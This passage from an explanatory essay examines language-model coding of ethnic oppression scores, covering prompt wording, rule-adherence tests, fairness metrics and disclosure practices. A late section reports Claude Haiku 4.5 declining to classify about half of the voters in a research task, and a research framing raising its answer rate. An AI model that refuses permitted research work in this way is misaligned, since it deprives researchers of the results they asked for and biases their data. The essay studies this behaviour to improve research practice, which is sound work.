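| The reference labels are inconsistent | "magrebin" gets a 1 and "North African" a 4 in Algeria |
| The researchers have to make a new decision of substance | Whether French rule should still count for a majority that now governs Algeria |

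Only the ambiguous rule needs rewording. Rewriting the rules to reproduce "magrebin" and "North African" would raise accuracy by adding an inconsistency to the prompt.

Tai and Li tested their codebook edits on texts they hadn't used to write those edits. In the Pakistani codebook, the category "Other" was defined mostly by what it excluded. After they stated when to use it and clarified the neighbouring category of assassination, Llama's F1 for "Other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535 on 1,045 new reports. The average over all categories hardly changed, as expected, since the edits clarified only one boundary.

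Some edits helped only the model whose errors inspired them. In a codebook on how politicians claim credit for European summits, an edit based on the errors of Gemma, another open model, raised Gemma's F1 for one category by 0.044 and lowered Llama's by 0.029. Something similar could explain why the six rules helped Gemini and GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4o mini, if most of the errors behind the rules came from other models.

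The same codebook shows how much a written document can leave out. Its original coders, who had trained together, reached an alpha of 0.78, but according to Tai and Li, independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. The students who coded the oppression scores also discussed their cases, so the six rules may leave out some of what they agreed on. Giving the rules to new coders who had never met the students would show how much is missing.

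### Prompt wording and ethnicity

A prompt's wording can appear to matter more than it does. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) had models infer the race of 2,000 Florida voters from their names and counties, and compared the answers with the race the voters had given when they registered. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 7.2% to 76.5% across six prompts that asked for the same classification with different amounts of instruction.

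Answers outside the permitted categories counted as wrong and produced most of this range. The last column below leaves them out.

| Prompt | GPT-4o's accuracy | Invalid answers | Accuracy on valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 74.9% | 0 | 74.9% |
| Detailed instructions | 76.5% | 0 | 76.5% |
| Without the "expert" role | 69.3% | 147 | 74.8% |
| Five examples added | 47.8% | 859 | 83.8% |
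| Ten examples added | 55.7% | 568 | 77.8% |
| Name and location only | 7.2% | 1,842 | 91.1% |

The last column shows that removing the expert role barely changed GPT-4o's judgement, even though its accuracy fell by more than five points. It doesn't show that the shortest prompt was the best, because the model may have given valid answers mainly when the name was easy. Gemini 3.0 Flash, which gave few invalid answers, varied by only 3.6 points across the six prompts.

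Changing the settings had a more serious effect on some newer models. With its reasoning set to high, GPT-5.4 mini classified 91% of voters as white in a sample that was only a quarter white, and its accuracy across four states fell from 73% to 33%. A test of the oppression rules should therefore keep the model's settings fixed and count invalid answers separately from changed scores.

### A test plan for the six rules

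The following tests would show whether a model follows the rules for scoring oppression. All but the last compare the model's outputs with each other, and the last needs new human labels.

1. Repeat the unchanged prompt ten times. The share of scores that change is the background noise for the other tests.
2. Reword the rules in five ways without changing their meaning, to find the paraphrase floor that a rule's effect has to exceed.
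3. Shuffle the rules into five different orders, which should leave the scores unchanged.
4. Remove one rule at a time, the ablation missing from the original study, after writing down which scores should change. Without the mixed-ancestry rule, "half Black, half white" may get a lower score, but "Canadian" should not move.
5. Reverse the national-label rule and check whether the answers follow.
6. Score respondents in countries that played no part in writing the rules.

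An order effect could also come from conflicting rules in the prompt. The mixed-ancestry rule and the country rule conflict for some respondents, and a model may follow whichever comes last. If shuffling the rules mostly changes the scores of people with mixed ancestry, the researchers should decide which rule has priority and add that to the prompt.

Reversing a rule is a better test of whether a model follows it than removing the rule. If the score for "Canadian" stays at 1 without the national-label rule, the model may have been ignoring the rule, or it may follow the rule when present and reach the same answer without it. A reversed rule could read: "Treat a nationality given alone as the country's most oppressed group, unless an added word points to the dominant group." The score should then change only if the model follows the rule it is given.

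Here is how three invented models might score three people in Canada. All three give the same scores with the original rule, so they are equally accurate.

| Response | Original rule, all models | Reversed rule, model A | Reversed rule, model B | Reversed rule, model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canadian" | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| "English Canadian" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| "Cree" | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Model A follows the rule. It changes the score for the bare national label and leaves the other two scores unchanged. Model B does not follow the rule, and its answers still reflect its own associations. Model C raises its low scores in general because the prompt now mentions oppression more often, so it responds to the prompt without following the rule.

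A simple measure of adherence is the share of bare national labels that move to the required score, minus the share of other responses that wrongly move. If 28 of 40 national labels move correctly and 6 of 60 other responses move wrongly, the result is 70% − 10%, or 60 percentage points. This test needs no human annotation, so researchers could write extra responses for it, though they should choose countries where the most oppressed group would clearly score 5 under the threshold rule.

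Researchers would also have to remove any wording elsewhere in the prompt that contradicts the reversed rule, to avoid repeating the event-coding study's problem with leftover names. Because the reversed rule plainly misdescribes Canada, a capable model might understand it and still reject it. Presenting the rule as a coding convention for an exercise would make this less likely, and the model's explanation may show whether it happened.

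The no-evidence rule needs the separate test with news items. Testing all the models on an arbitrary rule, like the one in the elephant test, would also be useful. For instance, the prompt could require a score of 3 for anyone whose answer mentions a lighthouse.

For the last test, researchers could choose countries from the regions missing from the original sample, such as India, Nigeria and Japan. They should fix the wording of the rules beforehand and have new coders label the responses separately. They should compare the gain over the plain prompt rather than accuracy, because a model may know less about the new countries' history, which would lower its accuracy with both prompts. If the gain were much smaller than in the original ten countries, the rules probably succeeded there partly because their authors had already seen some of the cases.

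The first five tests require scoring the 334 original responses 27 times, or 9,018 scores per model. This would cost a few dollars on a cheap current model, but the new human labels would cost far more.

If a model keeps failing on one rule, researchers could have a program apply that rule instead. In the comparison by He and colleagues, an older system reached a macro-F1 of 0.824, compared with 0.633 for the best prompt. The older system used a model only to judge whether statements such as "the source threatened the target" followed from the text, and a hand-built decision tree turned those judgements into a category. For the threshold rule, a model could list which areas of life institutions had excluded a group from, and for how long, and a few lines of code could then decide whether the group qualified for a 4 or 5. The code would apply the threshold the same way every time, so researchers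 would only need to check the facts the model supplied.

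## Are rule-guided classifications fair?

Whether the oppression scores are fair depends on what "fair" means. It can mean that a model makes errors equally often for every group, that it treats people the same regardless of their group, or that it recognises differences between groups when, and only when, they are relevant.

An oppression score rates the group itself, unlike a hiring decision, so equal treatment can't be the standard for this task. A model that met that standard perfectly would give Black and white Americans the same score, and the scores would be useless.

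A narrower form of equal treatment, individual fairness, does apply. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) defines it as treating people similarly if they are similar with respect to the task. For oppression scores, this means scoring similar cases consistently, though the coders' own labels for "magrebin" and "North African" may be inconsistent.

### Errors that an average hides

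Gallegos and colleagues define group fairness as approximate parity on some measure *M*, such as accuracy or the false positive rate. For any two groups *G* and *G′*,

|*M*(*G*) − *M*(*G′*)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest gap that the researchers will tolerate. For oppression scores, a sensible choice of *M* is the average signed error (the model's score minus the coders' score), because overrating a group and underrating it have different consequences.

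In this invented country, 100 people answer the survey, and the model gives everyone in a group the same score.

| Group | People | Coders' score | Plain prompt | Rule-guided prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 70 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mixed ancestry | 15 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Little-known minority | 15 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| **Mean absolute error** | | | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| **Exact matches** | | | 30 | 70 |

The average error falls and the exact matches more than double, but only the majority's score becomes more accurate. The mixed-ancestry rule raises the score for people of mixed ancestry by one level, and the no-evidence rule lowers the little-known minority's score by two. A health researcher using these scores would wrongly conclude that the little-known minority had faced less oppression than people of mixed ancestry. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), a study of language model leaderboards, points out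 that overall scores often hide differences between demographic groups.

Tran and colleagues report correlations by country but no errors by group, so their results can't show whether anything like this happened. They released their dataset, so other researchers could rerun the test and check. Most groups in a sample of 334 are too small to analyse alone, but researchers could pool them by reference label and compare, say, the groups labelled 1 with those labelled 4.

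Any error on a group labelled 1 must be an overestimate, and any error on a group labelled 5 must be an underestimate, so the two groups' signed errors can be equal only if both are zero. If many of the labels are 1s, this limit would also explain part of the models' tendency to overestimate oppression.

Equal errors wouldn't prove that the scores were fair, either. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that equal performance across subgroups is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data reflect real-world disparities. Errors in oppression scores may differ because one group's history is harder to judge, and they may be equal even when the labels understate one group's oppression.

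### When a difference is relevant

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that fairness research has focused too much on equal treatment. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were based on the assumption that a model should treat groups alike. They propose measuring difference awareness, a model's ability to recognise when a difference between groups is relevant to the answer. For example, the American military draft applies to men but not to women, and a model that answers otherwise is wrong.

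They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Half of the questions in each set call for distinguishing between two groups, and the other half call for treating them the same. Each question offers a choice between the two groups and a "no difference" answer, and the results give two scores:

- DiffAware is the share of the questions calling for a distinction on which the model picks the correct group.
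- CtxtAware takes the number of those correct picks and divides it by the same number plus the times the model singled out a group when it should have treated both the same.

Suppose a model picks the correct group on 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and singles out a group on 200 of the 1,000 that don't. Its DiffAware score is 600/1,000 = 0.6, and its CtxtAware score is 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75. Random guessing would score a third on both. A model that singled out a group on every question, and picked the correct one whenever a distinction was called for, would score 1 on DiffAware but only 0.5 on CtxtAware.

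GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two established bias tests, but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. Anti-bias prompts lowered DiffAware in nearly every case on the three larger models that Wang and colleagues tested with them. A model could correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then answer that neither sex was when told to be fair. Prompts that encouraged attention to group differences raised DiffAware on questions about values but generally lowered CtxtAware, because the models also began to distinguish between groups they should have treated the same.

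The no-evidence rule gives a low score by default, which could also hide real differences. Researchers could check this by comparing pairs of respondents from the same country. The model should rank two people in the right order when their reference labels differ and give them the same score when their labels match. Counting the successes and failures would give versions of DiffAware and CtxtAware for each prompt.

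### Deciding relevance first

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspect that models can recognise relevant differences but default to the simpler rule of equal treatment when they have to answer in one step. Their method uses two steps. The model first reads two principles from the philosopher John Rawls, one about equal basic liberties and one that allows inequalities only if they most benefit the least advantaged, and decides whether group membership is relevant by answering "liberty" or "difference". It then answers the original question.

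They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on the four question sets about values. They compared the two-stage method with four one-step alternatives: the question alone, a request to reconsider the answer, Rawls's principles without the separate decision, and two worked examples from the same question set. The two-stage method had the best DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set.

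That count ignores what happened on the questions that called for equal treatment. This table compares the question alone with the two-stage method, averaged over the ten models:

| Question set | DiffAware | CtxtAware | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 33% → 52% | 39% → 48% | 29% → 40% |
| Offensive phrases | 24% → 53% | 87% → 85% | 60% → 72% |
| Affirmative action | 57% → 85% | 61% → 54% | 55% → 55% |
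| Cultural appropriation | 43% → 54% | 81% → 72% | 65% → 64% |

On affirmative action, the models did better on the questions that called for a distinction but about equally worse on the rest, so they answered no more questions correctly overall.

The first stage often did little to separate the two kinds of question. Half of the questions in each set should get the answer "difference", but Llama-3-8B gave that answer to nearly every question in all four sets, while GLM-5.1 gave it to fewer than 4% of the questions on cultural appropriation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the shortcut had moved to the first stage instead of disappearing. For a model like Llama, the method may have been mainly another general push towards treating groups differently.

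They also replaced the models' first-stage answers with the correct ones or their opposites. This hardly changed the final answers on harmful assumptions and offensive phrases, and Qwen3-8B even did better on offensive phrases with the wrong first-stage answers. On affirmative action, the correct first-stage answers raised average accuracy from 55% to 77%. Some of that gain is automatic, because "liberty" almost reveals the final answer. The gain still suggests that models do better on some questions when people decide beforehand which differences are relevant, which is the aim of the rules for oppression scores.

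The answers these tests count as correct are open to dispute. One question asks which of two groups, if either, should be the focus of a greater effort to increase its number of management analysts. The correct answer is Black Americans, who are underrepresented in that job. Someone who opposes affirmative action on principle would answer "neither" and would seem to lack difference awareness. Another question asks whether an atheist or a Turkish person should avoid wearing a nazar, a charm against the evil eye, to a costume party with a cash prize, and the correct answer is the atheist.

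Wang and colleagues state the value behind each set, accept that users may reject some of them, and generally advise against averaging across sets. They also acknowledge that half the sets are specific to the United States and the others probably reflect Western norms, which limits what the results can show about judgements of Algeria or Madagascar.

Oppression scores also mix facts with values. Whether a law barred a group from voting is a fact, but whether French rule should still count for a majority that now governs Algeria depends partly on the purpose of the score. Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem* separates different treatment of groups into harmful discrimination, realistic description, and equitable responses to historical oppression. Tran and colleagues intend their scores as descriptions. If a health agency used them to allocate money, an error in a score would result in unfair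 treatment.

### Is the agreement with the coders circular?

The same body of theory shaped the scale, the labels and the rules. It includes critical race theory, which studies how laws and institutions sustain racism, and work on how disadvantage accumulates. Agreement between the model and the coders therefore shows that the model can apply the theory, but not that the theory is right.

Another team might start from the theory that colonisation leaves a majority oppressed long after independence. It could label Algeria's majority 4, write a rule to fit, and find that a model's labels closely match its own. Both teams could then report a correlation of 0.85 while disagreeing about how to classify most people in Algeria.

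One reply is that all measurement needs definitions that somebody has to choose. The 22.5% weight on income in England's deprivation index is also a choice. Because the rules are written down, anyone can read the national-label rule, disagree with it and rerun the scores without it. That would be much harder with a human coder's unwritten habits or a model's associations.

This is a good answer to the charge that the scores are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they measure oppression. To show that, researchers need evidence that wasn't used to make the labels or the rules, such as systematic records of discriminatory laws, or separate ratings by scholars and members of the groups in each country.

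Checking the scores against health data creates a second circularity, because the scale's definitions include health. Level 1 includes having no excess health risk because of ethnicity, and level 5 includes severe health risk. A model that has learned that a group has poor health might raise the group's score for that reason. If a researcher then found that groups with high scores had worse health, the definitions could have produced part of the relationship. Anyone studying how oppression affects health should first remove health from the definitions and rescore the groups.

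### Should researchers rank groups at all?

Some objections would apply even if the scores were accurate. Gallegos and colleagues point out that labelling social groups can make the boundaries between them seem legitimate and reinforce existing hierarchies. An oppression scale also ranks the groups, measuring slavery, forced assimilation and antisemitism by the same standard. Because level 5 is for the most oppressed group in a society, this encourages groups to compete for that position. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the scores cover only ethnicity, not gender, sexual orientation or disability, so people with very different experiences of exclusion can get the same score.

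Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, criticises AI ethics for giving quantified work authority at the expense of lived experience. That criticism partly applies here. Tran and colleagues value free-text answers because they let people describe themselves in their own terms, but the respondents had no say in how their answers were scored. Someone who wrote "Arabo-musulman" might disagree with both the coders' score of 1 and the models' score of 4.

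The main argument for measuring structural disadvantage is that it persists when researchers stop recording it. In their work on difference awareness, Wang and colleagues argue that ignoring group membership hides past discrimination and makes it easier to blame present gaps on innate differences. They also cite medical research in which algorithms that ignored race could be worse at correcting racial disparities than algorithms that used it. Gallegos and colleagues have concerns about labels but accept that assessing disparities requires information about groups.

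These arguments give more support to measuring disadvantage than to ranking groups. Researchers could record whether a country's laws restricted a group's voting, schooling or land ownership, and when each restriction ended. Tran and colleagues suggest that splitting the task into parts such as legal status, economic exclusion and exposure to violence might change how well the models perform. Separate measures are less convenient in a statistical analysis than a single number, but they are easier to check and don't require anyone to decide whether one group has suffered more than another.

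### Group scores and individual lives

An oppression score describes a group, although the model is prompted to rate "my situation". People who give the same answer in the same country should get the same score, however different their lives are. A surgeon whose parents emigrated from Ghana and a farm worker descended from enslaved people might both write "Black" in the United States. Using their shared score to decide either person's medical treatment or benefits would itself be stereotyping.

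The same limit affects statistical analysis. If 500 respondents belong to five groups, the dataset contains only five oppression scores, one per group. An analysis that treats the respondents' scores as 500 independent measurements will overstate how certain its results are.

### When a model declines to answer

A model that refuses to classify some people can distort a dataset even if all its answers are correct. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) had three language models infer race from the names of 19,998 North Carolina voters, who had reported their own race when registering. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only about half of the voters, and 89.3% of its labels were correct. Pyethnicity, a specialised tool trained on voter records, labelled everyone, and 90.0% of its labels were correct for the voters Haiku had also labelled. Haiku's accuracy was high partly because it skipped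 harder names.

Haiku left 75.0% of Black voters unlabelled, compared with 67.5% of white, 29.4% of Asian and 18.2% of Hispanic voters. Its labels put the Black share of the sample at 9.7%, when the true share was 25%. They also made white voters appear about 10.3 years older than Black voters on average, when the true gap was 4.3 years. Haiku's choice of which voters to label accounted for 4.4 of the 6.0 extra years, and wrong labels accounted for the rest.

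Reweighting the racial groups to their true sizes can't fix this, because Haiku answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters, so the Black voters it did label were not typical of all Black voters. Replacing the "Unknown" answers with pyethnicity's labels almost eliminated the error in the age gap, but it increased the error in the difference in Democratic registration between Black and white voters.

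Adding an "insufficient evidence" answer to the oppression scale would carry a similar risk. A model would probably give that answer most often for unfamiliar group names, which would exclude the people who wrote them. If older or rural people used those names more often, the remaining respondents would misrepresent the group. Pressing the model to answer, however, can lower its accuracy. In a test on 200 voters, a prompt that presented the task as academic research raised the share that Haiku labelled from 50% to 82%, but its accuracy on those it labelled fell from 80% to 61%.

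### What researchers should disclose

Tran and colleagues cite the US National Academies, which call on researchers to define race and ethnicity on principled grounds, disclose where their data come from, and examine the limits of their categories. Pipal and colleagues recommend reporting both how many cases a tool labels and how accurate it is, and archiving the tool's version, the prompts, and the raw outputs.

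A responsible report of oppression scores would include:

- the full prompt, the exact model and settings, the date and the raw answers
- the theory behind the scale and rules, and any overlap between the definitions and the outcome under study
- who made the labels, what they knew about each country at first hand, and how often they agreed before discussing cases
- the average signed error for each group, or for each level of the scale where groups are small, with the number of people behind each figure
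- the share of each group that the model declined to score, and how the analysis handled those people
- the main results with and without the national-label and mixed-ancestry rules, since a finding that depends on either rule may be a product of that rule
- a warning against using the scores for decisions about individuals
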